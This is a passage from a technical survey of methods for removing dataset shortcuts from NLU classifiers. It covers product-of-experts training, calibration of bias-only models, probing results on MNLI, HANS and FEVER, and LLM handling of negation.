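Joshi and colleagues applied this to RoBERTa-large models they had trained on data in which the feature did not predict the label. Removing "!!" had no significant effect on accuracy. About 300 steps removed most of the overlap information, and accuracy on high-overlap non-entailments fell sharply at about the same point. Accuracy over all development pairs fell less. When they removed negation, accuracy stayed high for longer and then dropped suddenly.

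Their explanation is that a necessary feature combines with others into a composite feature, such as "not good", and that deleting the part also deletes the composite. But the composite need not be lost. In the four-sentence language, let n be 1 for "is" and −1 for "isn't", and let a be 1 for "delicious" and −1 for "disappointing". The sentiment is then s = n · a. A vector that holds only s gives the right label for every sentence and contains no information about the verb, because each verb is equally common in both classes. The model needs n to compute s, but if it stores s separately, deleting n afterwards does not affect the label.

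RoBERTa evidently did not store its predictions for high-overlap pairs separately from the overlap itself. The loss may also come from the amount deleted, since 300 steps remove almost a third of the vector's 1,024 dimensions. Deleting 300 random directions would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Biases that become easier to find

The debiasing methods built on a bias-only model do not delete anything from the representation. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that models that rely less on overlap represent it more clearly. They trained BERT with various methods and fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from BERT's vectors whether a pair has the biased feature. The probing data contained equal numbers of pairs with and without the feature.

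Accuracy alone does not show how easily a probe finds the feature, so they also measured compression. Suppose a sender has to transmit 1,000 yes-or-no answers to someone who already has the vectors. Without a probe, this takes 1,000 bits. With a probe trained on the answers already sent, the remaining answers take fewer bits because many are predictable. Compression is the number of bits needed without the probe divided by the number needed with it, so a total of 250 bits with the probe gives a compression of 4. A feature that the probe learns accurately from few examples has high compression.

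The table shows results for word overlap on MNLI, averaged over five runs. The last column gives accuracy on the HANS non-entailments that test the overlap heuristic.

| Training | Compression | HANS non-entailments |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained BERT, not fine-tuned | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9 |
| Product, bias-only model with overlap features | 4.0 | 65.3 |
| Product, small BERT as bias-only model | 4.2 | 73.1 |
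| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 53.2 |
| Focal loss, small BERT as bias-only model | 4.9 | 74.0 |

Fine-tuning on MNLI made overlap easier to find, and every debiasing method made it easier still. Negation words in FEVER also became easier to find, but the effect was smaller, with compression rising from 2.97 to at most 3.31. Strengthening the focal loss by increasing γ from 1 to 4 raised compression further. The change was mostly specific to the biases. Nine other linguistic properties, such as tense and sentence length, were about as easy to find after debiasing as after ordinary fine-tuning.

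Mendelson and Belinkov report a positive correlation between robustness and compression in six of seven comparisons, the exception being negation words in MNLI. But each comparison covers only six to eight models, and none of the correlations would be statistically significant at the 5% level by itself. Some models also don't fit the pattern. On SNLI, for example, two of the debiased models had lower compression for overlap than the ordinary model but still did better on HANS.

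Composite features are one possible explanation. A model that distinguishes "The actor paid the doctor" from "The doctor paid the actor" has to detect that the words match before it compares their roles, and a probe can pick up that match. Joshi and colleagues tested this on artificial sequences of ten numbers. In the first task, the label was 1 if the first two numbers were identical, and the presence of the number 2 was irrelevant. In the second, the presence of a 2 reversed the label. As they weakened the correlation between the 2 and the label in the training data, the 2 became harder to find in the model's representation in the first task but stayed easy to find in the second, even with no correlation.

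The probing was also repeated with RoBERTa-large on MNLI. The table gives compression. Group DRO trains the model on whichever combination of label and feature currently has the highest loss.

| Training | Overlap | Negation | "!!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.5 | 2.6 | 47.6 |
| Balanced subsample | 3.6 | 2.6 | 10.2 |
| Product | 4.2 | 2.8 | 42.9 |
| Focal loss | 3.9 | 2.9 | 48.5 |
| Group DRO | 4.7 | 2.8 | 14.7 |

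As the explanation predicts, no method made overlap or negation harder to find. Balancing and group DRO reduced the compression of "!!" by more than two thirds, but the product reduced it only slightly and focal loss did not reduce it at all. Even at a compression of 10.2, "!!" is easier to find than overlap is in any of the models. How clearly a feature appears in the representation is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses it.

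Focal loss and the product may raise compression for another reason. A main model can subtract an overstated bias, as it does in the Dependent dataset, only if it detects the feature. Raising γ makes focal loss subtract more, which is consistent with the rise in compression with γ. Nobody appears to have separated this effect from that of composite features. Mendelson and Belinkov caution that greater extractability is not necessarily bad.

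### A contrastive method with the opposite result

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, regard the same probing results as a defect and try to remove biased features from the representation during training. They use contrastive learning, which pulls the vectors of some pairs of examples together and pushes others apart. A small BERT serves as the bias-only model, and training has three main parts:

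- The team collects the training examples that the bias-only model gets wrong with a confidence of at least 0.6. In these, the biased feature probably points to the wrong label.
- For each training example, the method pulls its vector towards those of 150 collected examples that have the same label and are least similar to it.
- It pushes the vector away from those of examples with other labels, including the one that the bias-only model represents most similarly.

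The contrastive loss pulls an entailment with high overlap towards entailments without high overlap and pushes it away from non-entailments with high overlap. This loss has a weight of 0.1, and ordinary cross-entropy has a weight of 0.9. The table compares the result with earlier methods on MNLI, all using the same bias-only model.

| Training | Compression, overlap | Compression, negation | MNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy |
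|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.29 | 2.44 | 84.2 | 61.2 |
| Product | 3.68 | 2.47 | 81.6 | 67.3 |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.34 | 2.70 | 84.2 | 64.9 |
| Contrastive | 2.79 | 1.88 | 84.2 | 68.3 |

Only the contrastive method made both biases harder to find, and it lost no accuracy on MNLI. On FEVER-Symmetric it raised accuracy from 56.5% to 63.3%. So performance on these test sets can improve without the bias becoming easier to find. This agrees with the four-sentence example, where a vector can hold the verdict without holding the feature used to reach it.

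The method reduces the features but does not remove them. The probe still detected overlap with 85% accuracy, compared with 77% in Mendelson and Belinkov's pretrained BERT, which had not been trained on NLI labels. The method's lead over the product on HANS also depends on the confidence threshold of 0.6. At the four other thresholds that Lyu and colleagues tried, HANS accuracy was between 64.9% and 67.1%, slightly below the product's 67.3%. They do not report entailments and non-entailments separately, so some of the gain may come from a weaker tendency to predict "entailment".

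Lyu and colleagues also assume the usual split and aim at p(y|x^g), which is only 0.5 for "isn't disappointing". Their method can do better because it acts on the vector after BERT has processed the whole text.

### Whether large language models learn the combinations

Joshi and colleagues think debiasing can do little about necessary features, because the underlying problem is that models fail to learn rare combinations. They suggest that large language models may do better because these models already represent many constructions well, can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt instead of a biased training set, and can be prompted to reason step by step.

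*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested the last two ideas on models of that time. Adding examples to the prompt often lowered scores. On HANS non-entailment cases that target the overlap heuristic, LLaMA2-Chat-70B scored 40.7% with a plain instruction and 3.6% with three solved MNLI examples added. Asking it to reason step by step, without examples, raised the score to 69.7%. GPT-4 scored 100% with the plain instruction. But on cases where the hypothesis was a continuous stretch of the premise that did not follow from it, GPT-4 scored 73.5% with the plain instruction and 61.3% when asked to reason step by step.

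Yuan and colleagues also added irrelevant clauses such as "and green is not red" to ordinary hypotheses, which lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 85.6% to 54.3%. This tests whether a model can ignore an irrelevant negation, so it provides little evidence about whether the model can combine a relevant negation with other information. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) examined inferences in which negation matters, using rules that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". Models that scored above 90% overall generally handled negation well, but without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o scored at or below chance on three of the inference patterns.

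Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, provide the closest test of the calculation with "isn't". They gave models an assumption such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and a claim such as "John visited PlaceA", and asked whether the claim must be true, must be false or cannot be determined. When the events match, the claim is true if both sentences have a negation or neither does. When all four combinations are equally common, knowing whether just one of the sentences has a negation doesn't help predict the answer. If the events differ, the answer is "cannot be determined" and negation should have no effect.

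Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, was nearly perfect when the events matched and scored 98.9% when it had to pick the relevant assumption from three. But of the seven models of about this size that Doan and colleagues tried, four scored below 60% when the events did not match.

They also looked for the combination inside Qwen3-8B. They searched for a part of its internal state that they could replace with the corresponding part from another prompt, so that the answer changed as if only one property of the input had changed. At the end of the claim, this worked both for the claim's own negation and for whether the two sentences agreed in polarity, with success rates of 88.1% and 99.9% respectively under the most demanding check. At the point where the model gives its answer, the rate for negation had fallen to 13.3%, while the rate for agreement was still 99.3%. The model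 seems to compute the combination and carry it forward without a separate record of the negation, although at that point agreement cannot be distinguished from the decision between "true" and "false".

Performance was worse on natural sentences. The test used 155 sets of four MNLI pairs, with a negation in the premise, the hypothesis, both or neither. Qwen3-8B got 80.2% of the pairs right, but all four pairs in only 54.8% of the sets. For Phi-4 Mini, a smaller model that had also done well on the artificial task, the figures were 54.8% and 18.1%. So these models can combine negation with content when the wording is simple, but much less reliably in ordinary text.

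A model may form the right combination of features and still predict the wrong word. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six open models prompts such as "An animal that cannot fly is a" and compared the probabilities of a right and a wrong next word. The right word had the higher probability in 92–97% of the prompts without a negation but in only 45–58% of those with one, where guessing gives 50%. Yet adding the negation shifted the probabilities in the right direction in at least 95% of cases. In the two models they examined closely, the middle layers build a representation of the negated phrase as a whole, so that "not gas" promotes "solid". Later layers promote the word that usually goes with the unnegated phrase, such as "bird" after "fly". Blocking attention to earlier words in the later layers raised accuracy on the negated prompts to 64–69%,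 although the cut-off layer was chosen afterwards for each model to give the best result.

Commercial models make a similar mistake in open-ended questions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted a negation into questions that a model had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. Models did this more often when they had been more confident in the original answer, though knowing the answer should make it easier to exclude. Few people ask such questions, and newer models have since replaced these two.

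Fine-tuning on negated questions can introduce a new bias. After Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B on correct alternative answers, it changed its answer in 97% of cases, up from 58%. But within each category of answer, such as cities, a single stock reply made up 92% of its responses on average. When that stock reply was the answer the question excluded, the fine-tuned model changed its answer in only 18.8% of cases, compared with 34.2% before training.

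## When the bias-only model misjudges the bias

Even if x^g and x^b are independent given the label, dividing by p(y|x^b) works only if the bias-only model estimates that probability well. Suppose positive and negative reviews are equally common. The wording of one review gives a probability of 0.6 that it is positive, and its biased features give 0.7. The whole text then gives

0.6 × 0.7 / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.778

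If the bias-only model gives positive a probability of 0.7, division returns 0.6. If it gives an overconfident 0.9, division yields 0.778/0.9 = 0.86 for positive and 0.222/0.1 = 2.22 for negative, which rescale to 0.28 and 0.72. The main model then classifies the review as negative, although the review's wording and biased features both favour positive.

An estimate that is too low leaves part of the bias in place. The table gives the main model's probability of "positive" for this review and for one with the same biased features but mildly negative wording.

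| Bias-only output | Wording gives 0.6 | Wording gives 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 0.7 (correct) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

An error of 0.1 in either direction is enough to mislabel one of the two reviews. In log odds, the bias-only model's full error carries over to the main model with the opposite sign.

### Two theorems on calibration

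A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that 70% of the texts to which it gives 0.7 for a label have that label. Calibration doesn't require high accuracy, so a model that sees only the claim in a fact-verification pair may be right 60% of the time and still be perfectly calibrated. Xiong and colleagues prove two theorems about bias-only models that are not calibrated. Both assume two labels, conditional independence and a main model whose output is exactly proportional to p(y|x)/b_y, where b_y is the bias-only model's probability for label y.

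Theorem 1 also assumes that the labels are equally common. It considers the set S(l) of all texts to which the bias-only model gives the same probability l for label 0. The calibration error on this set is

|l − p(y = 0|S(l))|

The true value of p(y = 0|x^b) can vary within S(l), but only within ε of some value l₀. Debiasing performance is the share of texts in S(l) for which the same label is most likely under both the main model and p(y|x^g). According to the theorem, once the calibration error exceeds a threshold δ, performance declines as the error grows. The proof shows only that performance cannot improve, which is slightly weaker than showing that it declines.

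The threshold depends on l₀, on ε and on how clear the texts are. The last of these is

α = min over x^g of max over y of p(y|x^g)

which is the certainty that x^g provides for the least clear text. If the true bias is 0.7 and the wording of a review gives 0.6, any bias estimate above 0.778 flips the label. If the wording gives 0.95, the estimate has to exceed 0.978. Calibration should therefore matter more in language tasks, where people often disagree about the right label, than in tasks where every example is clear.

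Theorem 2 concerns accuracy on data like the training set. Let ŷ be the more probable label given the whole text. The main model predicts the other label if and only if

b_ŷ > p(ŷ|x)

This follows from comparing p(ŷ|x)/b_ŷ with (1 − p(ŷ|x))/(1 − b_ŷ), since the first is smaller exactly when b_ŷ is larger than p(ŷ|x). In the example, b_ŷ is 0.9 and p(ŷ|x) is 0.778. Overconfident bias-only models meet this condition more often, so calibrating them should improve accuracy on and off the training distribution. Calibrating an underconfident model should remove more of the bias but lower accuracy on the training distribution.

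### Temperature scaling and Dirichlet calibration

Xiong and colleagues found that the usual bias-only models for MNLI and FEVER are poorly calibrated, and added a calibration step before training the main model. They tried two methods. Temperature scaling divides the bias-only model's logits z by a single number T:

b̃ = softmax(z/T)

A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. For example, a T of about 2.6 turns 0.9 into 0.7. The same T applies to every text and label, so the most probable label never changes.

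Dirichlet calibration has more freedom:

b̃ = softmax(W ln b + c)

With three labels, W is a 3 × 3 matrix and c is a list of three numbers, so the method can correct each label differently and change which label is most probable. Both methods choose their parameters by minimising cross-entropy. Dirichlet calibration adds a penalty on c and on the off-diagonal entries of W to prevent overfitting.

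The table shows the accuracy of BERT with product training, averaged over five runs. The bias-only model received only the claim on FEVER and only word-overlap features on MNLI.

| Training | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.1 | 56.5 | 84.2 | 61.2 |
| Product | 84.0 | 62.0 | 82.8 | 68.1 |
| Product, temperature scaling | 82.0 | 63.3 | 83.9 | 69.1 |
| Product, Dirichlet calibration | 87.1 | 65.9 | 84.1 | 70.7 |

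Results on the two shifted test sets improved in the same order as the calibration. The claim-only model's average calibration error was 7.1 percentage points before calibration, 6.2 after temperature scaling and 1.7 after Dirichlet calibration. For the overlap model, the figures were 9.8, 7.7 and 4.5.

Better calibration may not explain all of the gain. Dirichlet calibration also raised the overlap model's accuracy from 54.8% to 69.9%, so it corrected many of the model's predictions as well as its confidence. The standard deviations of the HANS scores across runs were 1.5 to 3.4 points, so a gain of 2.6 points is uncertain. On FEVER, some of the gain may come from the label proportions. Dividing by a bias-only model that reflects the training proportions removes their effect, which helps on a balanced test set.

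The hypothesis-only model for MNLI was underconfident, and the results agree with Theorem 2. Dirichlet calibration slightly lowered MNLI accuracy, from 83.2% to 82.7%, and slightly raised accuracy on pairs whose surface patterns point to the wrong label, from 76.8% to 77.6%.

Learned-mixin, which learns a weight g for the bias-only model on each text, was an exception. Calibration improved its results on FEVER-Symmetric but lowered its HANS accuracy from 65.5% to 63.2% with temperature scaling and to 62.7% with Dirichlet calibration. The theorems do not cover this method. Temperature scaling raises the bias-only probabilities to the power 1/T before rescaling them, and learned-mixin raises them to the power g, so multiplying g by T cancels the temperature scaling exactly.

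Calibration also made little difference on images. In a nine-class subset of ImageNet, the bias-only model used only small patches, so it relied mostly on texture. With texture and class balanced in the evaluation, the product scored 94.3% without calibration, 94.5% with temperature scaling and 94.3% with Dirichlet calibration. Xiong and colleagues suggest that people disagree less about whether a picture shows a bird than about whether a sentence is entailed. That would make α larger and calibration errors less harmful.

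### Weak models in place of a named bias

If the bias hasn't been identified, a deliberately weak model, such as the small BERT of Sanh and colleagues, can serve as the bias-only model. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, weakened theirs by limiting its training data. They trained a BERT of the same size as the main model on 2,000 MNLI examples for three epochs.

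They chose this approach after an experiment with an artificial bias. They added a code for one of the labels to 30% of MNLI's hypotheses, and in most of these the code matched the correct label. Early in training, BERT classified almost all test pairs with a correct code correctly and almost all pairs with an incorrect code wrongly. A BERT trained on only 2,000 examples scored 98% on pairs with a correct code, 8% on pairs with an incorrect code, and 61% on pairs without a code.

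The product with this shallow model raised accuracy on HANS from 61.5% to 68.5%, about as much as the product with hand-picked overlap features (67.9%). But it lowered MNLI accuracy from 84.5% to 80.7%, while the hand-picked features lowered it only to 82.9%. The shallow model had probably learned several biases and so reduced the influence of more training examples. Learning several biases can also be useful. Utama and colleagues trained models on MNLI with confidence regularisation and tested them on four other inference datasets. Using the shallow model raised accuracy on all four, by 1.1 points on average, while using the overlap features raised it on two and lowered it on two.

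The shallow model is overconfident by design. Utama and colleagues chose the training set size and number of epochs so that the model was 60–70% accurate on unseen training examples and made more than 90% of its predictions with confidence above 0.9. Its average confidence must therefore exceed its accuracy by at least 14 points. They considered overconfidence important for identifying biased examples, but that view conflicts with Theorem 1.

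The evidence favours calibration. When Xiong and colleagues applied Dirichlet calibration to a shallow model of the same kind, HANS accuracy rose from 69.0% to 70.7% and MNLI accuracy from 80.7% to 82.3%. Utama and colleagues used a partial remedy called annealing, which raises the shallow model's probabilities to a power that falls from 1 to 0.8 during training. This is temperature scaling with T rising from 1 to 1.25, except that they fixed the schedule in advance instead of fitting T to the labels. Annealing raised MNLI accuracy by 1.2 points but lowered HANS accuracy by 1.7.

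### When the weak model learns the task

Calibrating the weak model does not help if it has learned task-relevant features. In the opening example, a weak model that has learned both the biased features and the wording outputs 0.778. This model is perfectly calibrated, but dividing by its output leaves 0.5, so the main model learns nothing from the wording. The division removes the evidence from x^g for the same reason that it removed the evidence from "delicious" when a thumbs-up symbol repeated it.

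Weak models differ in how much they learn besides the bias. Utama and colleagues trained ten shallow models and tested them on MNLI pairs that simple bias-only models get wrong. The nine that trained successfully scored 56–59% on pairs where an overlap model fails and 48–50% on pairs where a hypothesis-only model fails, well above the 33% expected from guessing. Some of this accuracy may come from using one bias on pairs where the other misleads, but some probably comes from using what the sentences mean.

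The small BERT of Sanh and colleagues behaves more like a pure overlap detector on HANS, with 99.8% accuracy on entailments and 0.4% on non-entailments. But it scored 46.7% on the hard MNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, so it does not rely on the hypothesis alone. Product-of-experts training with this small BERT as the bias model improved the main model on HANS but not on those hard pairs, where it scored 76.5%, compared with 77.0% after ordinary training.

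In their work on mixed capacity ensembles, Clark and colleagues first trained the smaller model alone, then froze it and used it as the bias-only model. Performance was always poor, sometimes close to chance. They suspected that the smaller models were strong enough to learn far more than the bias, forcing the main model to avoid valid ways of doing the task. The smaller image model, for example, reached about 81% accuracy alone. Training the two models together with a penalty for shared evidence worked better, but not when both were the same size.

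A simple pattern can be valid knowledge. For example, the answer to a "How many" question should be a number, and a model can learn this from the question alone. To keep such knowledge, Clark and colleagues let the smaller model rule out answers at test time if it gave them a very low probability. On VQA-CP, this raised accuracy from 66.1% to 68.4%. Without the independence constraint, it raised accuracy from 37.3% to 59.1%, which suggests that the larger model in that version had lost much of its ability to reject unsuitable answers.

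### Whether easy examples are biased

Many debiasing methods reduce the influence of any training example that the bias-only model gets right. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested whether an ordinary classifier relies on the bias in such examples. They examined "easy" examples from MNLI and FEVER, those that both an ordinary BERT and a bias-only model classify correctly. The bias-only model was either a BERT given only the hypothesis or claim, or a small BERT given the whole text.

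To find out which words a model relied on, they deleted one token at a time and measured how much the logit of the correct label fell:

e(x_j) = f(x)_y − f(x without x_j)_y

This gives one number per token. They computed the cosine similarity between the two models' lists, which is 1 if both models give the tokens the same relative importance. For 1,000 examples, two annotators also judged from these numbers whether the models had used similar evidence. Their judgements agreed closely with the similarity scores and provided the threshold for counting two models as different.

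The ordinary BERT and the bias-only model relied on different evidence in 32% of the easy MNLI examples, whichever bias-only model was used. On FEVER, the share was about a third with the claim-only model and close to half with the small BERT. In one MNLI pair, the bias-only model predicted contradiction mostly because of "never" in the hypothesis, while the ordinary BERT also used "worked" in the premise and the whole phrase "never worked". Differences on FEVER were most common among supported claims and least common among refuted ones, where both models tended to use the same cues.

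When the bias-only model saw only the hypothesis or claim, the test compared only the tokens in that part. A classifier that also relied heavily on the premise could still count as similar, so the true share of differences may be higher. But as Amirkhani and Pilehvar point out, a classifier that uses different evidence may just be using a different bias.

They conclude that giving less weight to all easy examples wastes training data. This is a stronger objection to deleting examples than to product training. In product training, the main model stays neutral on "pizza" because many small updates from positive reviews balance a few large ones from negative reviews. Restoring the full weight of some positive reviews would upset this balance, unless those reviews had no effect on how the model treats "pizza".

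### Guiding the product with token attributions

Two years later, Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023), in *Guide the Learner*, turned the comparison into a training method. For each example, they compute how strongly each token influences each model's output, using gradients in place of deletions. The cosine similarity ρ between the two sets of scores then determines how the loss combines the product with ordinary cross-entropy:

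loss = ρ* · product loss + a(1 − ρ*) · cross-entropy, where ρ* = ρ^(p̂_y^β)

Here p̂_y is the combined probability of the correct label, and a and β are fixed settings. If the models use the same tokens, ρ is near 1 and the example gets the product loss. If they use different tokens and the combined prediction is correct, the example gets mostly cross-entropy. For example, with ρ = 0.4 and β = 1, ρ* is 0.42 when p̂_y is 0.95 and 0.91 when p̂_y is 0.1, so examples that the combined model gets wrong keep most of the product loss.

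The next table gives accuracy over six runs. The bias-only model for MNLI was a small BERT. For FEVER, it was a small BERT in the second row and a claim-only model in the last two rows.

| Training | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.7 | 62.9 | 85.2 | 56.5 |
| Product | 81.1 | 68.0 | 80.1 | 62.7 |
| Product plus cross-entropy, fixed mix | 83.3 | 66.6 | 86.1 | 65.2 |
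| Product plus cross-entropy, mixed by attribution | 82.8 | 68.1 | 85.5 | 67.0 |

On HANS, the method matches the plain product and loses less accuracy on MNLI. On FEVER-Symmetric, it beats the plain product by 4.3 points, but part of that gain comes from using a different bias-only model. Replacing the small BERT with the claim-only model raised the accuracy of a fixed mix from 62.6% to 65.2%. Using attributions added another 1.8 points, which is less than the standard deviation between runs.

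Modarressi and colleagues reran the earlier methods because the published code often gave results that differed significantly from those in the papers. For example, the jointly trained product-of-experts model of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues scored 64.3% on FEVER-Symmetric in their rerun, compared with about 66% in the original paper.

### One bias expert for each label

Another way to keep the weak model from learning the task is to change what it predicts. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compares a model trained to choose among all three labels with models trained on yes-or-no questions such as "entailment or not". The three-label model became confident more slowly than the yes-or-no models on examples where the bias helps and sooner on examples where it misleads, which is the reverse of what a bias-only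 model should do.

They suggest that competition between labels is partly responsible. In a three-label model, lowering the probability of one label must raise that of at least one other. A neutral pair with neither of the standard cues, high overlap and negation, can therefore get a confident "neutral" prediction and count as biased.

Their method trains one small BERT for each label, called a bias expert, and uses another small BERT to weight the training examples. If q is the probability this second model gives the correct label, the entailment expert gives each entailment the weight q^α and every other pair the weight (1 − q)^α. With α = 0.2, an entailment with q = 0.95 has a weight of 0.99 and one with q = 0.05 has a weight of 0.55, so the expert concentrates on entailments that are easy to recognise. Product training then uses a softmax over the three experts' outputs as the bias-only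 prediction and adds some ordinary cross-entropy.

The following HANS results show the contribution of each part.

| Bias-only model | HANS average | Entailments | Non-entailments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-label models | 67.9 | 94.5 | 41.4 |
| Three-label models with weighting | 68.5 | 94.4 | 42.7 |
| One expert per label | 70.0 | 94.9 | 45.0 |
| One expert per label with weighting | 72.6 | 93.5 | 51.8 |

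Accuracy rose by 10.4 points on non-entailments and fell by only 1 point on entailments, so the gain does not come mainly from predicting "entailment" less often. MNLI accuracy fell from 83.1% to 82.7%. On FEVER-Symmetric, the full method scored 68.1%, compared with 63.1% for ordinary training.

These results are hard to explain with the calibration theorems. The weighting deliberately distorts the experts' probabilities, and there is no guarantee that the softmax over their outputs estimates p(y|x^b). Better separation of the bias from the task may have outweighed the poorer calibration. Jeon and colleagues did not test whether calibrating the experts would help. They acknowledge that most shifted test sets lack validation data for choosing settings such as α, and that using a separate expert for each label takes more memory as the number of labels grows.

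### General Greedy De-bias

Han and colleagues address the case in which the bias-only model is so confident that the main model has too little left to learn from. Their General Greedy De-bias fits one or more biased models first and trains the main model on what they leave unexplained. In the original version, the biased model's probability b_y is subtracted from the correct label's target of 1. With cross-entropy, this gives the loss

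−(1 − b_y) log p_y

so each example has the familiar weight 1 − b_y. An example that the biased model predicts with certainty has no weight at all. If whole groups of examples disappear in this way, the main model may fail to learn what those groups have in common.

The revised version uses the weight 1 − λb_y and increases λ from 0 to 1 during training, which Han and colleagues call curriculum regularisation. All examples have full weight at first, and the hard ones dominate later. A λ below 1 also limits the harm from an overconfident bias estimate. In the opening example with a bias-only output of 0.9, the ideal main model gives "positive" a probability of 0.28 at λ = 1 but 0.67 at λ = 0.5. But λ ends at 1, so any lasting benefit must come from what the network learned earlier in training.

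They tested this on images of handwritten digits whose background colour matched the digit 99.9% of the time. The table shows accuracy on test images where the colour never matches and on images like the training set.

| λ | Colour never matches | Colour matches as in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 9.0 | 99.9 |
| 0.95 | 58.8 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 68.3 | 91.4 |
| Rising from 0 to 1 | 67.0 | 99.6 |

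Leaving even 5% of the weight on the easiest examples restored accuracy on data like the training set. Increasing λ gradually restored nearly as much of that accuracy and kept most of the gain on the other images.

If the bias is unknown, the method can use a second copy of the main model as the biased model. Han and colleagues warn that pushing the main model away from the biased one does harm if the biased one has learned too much of the true relation. On the digit images where the colour never matches, the version with rising λ averaged 68.4% with a biased model restricted to local colour and 43.8% with a full copy of the main model.

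On Adversarial SQuAD, using a full copy raised the F1 score, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, from 46.6 to 48.4. Han and colleagues think the gain was small because the copy captured few useful biases. When they added some adversarial passages to the training set, the method scored 53.9, while ordinary training on the same data scored 50.1. The biased model can help the main model learn from exceptions only if the training set contains them.

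## Measuring shortcuts and dependence in current models

Two features are dependent in a corpus if they vary together among texts with the same label. A trained model relies on a feature if its predictions change when the feature changes. The conditional-independence assumption concerns only dependence, but recent work mostly measures reliance. Neither measurement can substitute for the other. In the Indicator dataset, for example, ordinary models relied heavily on a token that was independent of the rest of the text given the label.

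### Testing with the label held fixed

Testing single words for dependence requires only counting. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 positive reviews, of which 800 mention pizza. The word "superb" occurs in 240 of those 800 (30%) and in 40 of the other 200 (20%). To check whether chance could explain the difference, an analyst can shuffle the "mentions pizza" marks among the positive reviews many times and recount after each shuffle. On average, 224 reviews then have both the mark and "superb", and only about 0.3% of shuffles give 240 or more. The analyst repeats the test separately on the negative reviews, so that no mark moves from one label to the other.

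Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, analyse this procedure. If T is any measure of association, the p-value is

p = (number of shuffles with T at least as large as in the real data) / (number of shuffles)

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains why the test is valid. Among texts with the same label, conditional independence is ordinary independence, so if it holds, the real arrangement should look like any other. The test is valid for samples of any size because a label has only a few values. For a continuous conditioning variable, Chen and colleagues cite a theorem that no test can both control false alarms for every continuous distribution and detect dependence better than guessing.

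Grouping a finer scale into labels can create dependence between features. *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (2018) notes that independence given a variable does not imply independence given a coarser version of it. For example, "pizza" and "superb" might be independent among four-star reviews and among five-star reviews, but dependent among "positive" reviews if both words are more common in five-star reviews. The factorisation depends only on independence given the label the classifier predicts.

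Features of real text can fail a test of independence. *Testing independence in contamination models* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.11 between two measured features across 667 spam emails. If the features were independent, a correlation at least this strong would occur in roughly one in 200 samples of that size.

A detectable dependence may still do little harm. In the pizza example, the correction factor r(positive) for a review with both features is (240/280)/0.8, or 1.07. If the two features are independent among negative reviews, dividing out the bias changes the main model's odds by 7%, which would change a probability of 0.60 to 0.62. A dependence that is equally strong for both labels can cancel entirely, as with French and English reviews. After finding a dependence, the analyst should compare r(y) between labels.

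### Estimating the conditional mutual information

Testing one word at a time misses dependence that appears only in combinations of words. The conditional mutual information covers all of it, but estimating it for whole texts is difficult. Mukherjee, Asnani and Kannan (2019), in *CCMI*, turn the problem into classification. With a discrete label, their approach reduces to three steps:

- Take the real combinations of x^b and x^g.
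- Make an equal number of false combinations by swapping x^b between texts with the same label.
- Train a classifier to estimate the probability γ that a combination is real.

The ratio γ/(1 − γ) then estimates the correction factor r(y), which is how much more common the combination is than it would be under independence. The method therefore estimates the factorisation's error for each text. The average of log r(y) over the real combinations is the conditional mutual information. In the pizza example, it is only 0.006 bits among the positive reviews.

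The classifier has to be calibrated and able to learn combinations of variables. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that a linear classifier given two correlated normal variables outputs 0.5 everywhere, so the estimated mutual information is zero however strong the correlation is. The same would happen in corpus B. They also found that the standard nearest-neighbour estimator failed beyond about five dimensions, while theirs still worked with 100, though BERT's vectors have 768. With limited data, their estimate is very likely to exceed the true value by no more than a small error, but it can fall well below it, so a result near zero does not establish independence.

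### When x^g cannot be observed

A corpus has no marks showing which parts of its texts are task-relevant. An analyst could delete "pizza" and treat everything else as x^g, but "crust" and "mozzarella" would predict the missing word. Almost any topic word would fail a conditional-independence test for this reason. Moving "crust" to x^b removes the dependence between "crust" and "pizza" from the test, but the analyst then has to decide whether to move "crispy" too. The test result therefore depends on which words the analyst moves to x^b.

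One also cannot find the task-relevant features, x^g, by looking for those that best predict the label. *FiLoRA* (2026) gave a model either only core features or only spurious ones and compared how well its representations separated the labels. The differences were small, and in several cases the spurious features did as well or better.

It is easier to refute the assumption than to confirm it. If g is any function of x^g, such as whether the text contains "superb", then

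I(x^b; g(x^g)|y) ≤ I(x^b; x^g|y)

because g cannot contain information that x^g lacks. If people agree that "superb" is task-relevant, a dependence between it and "pizza" is enough to show that the assumption fails. Finding no dependence for a hundred such words would leave open a dependence on the rest of x^g.

### Partial information decomposition

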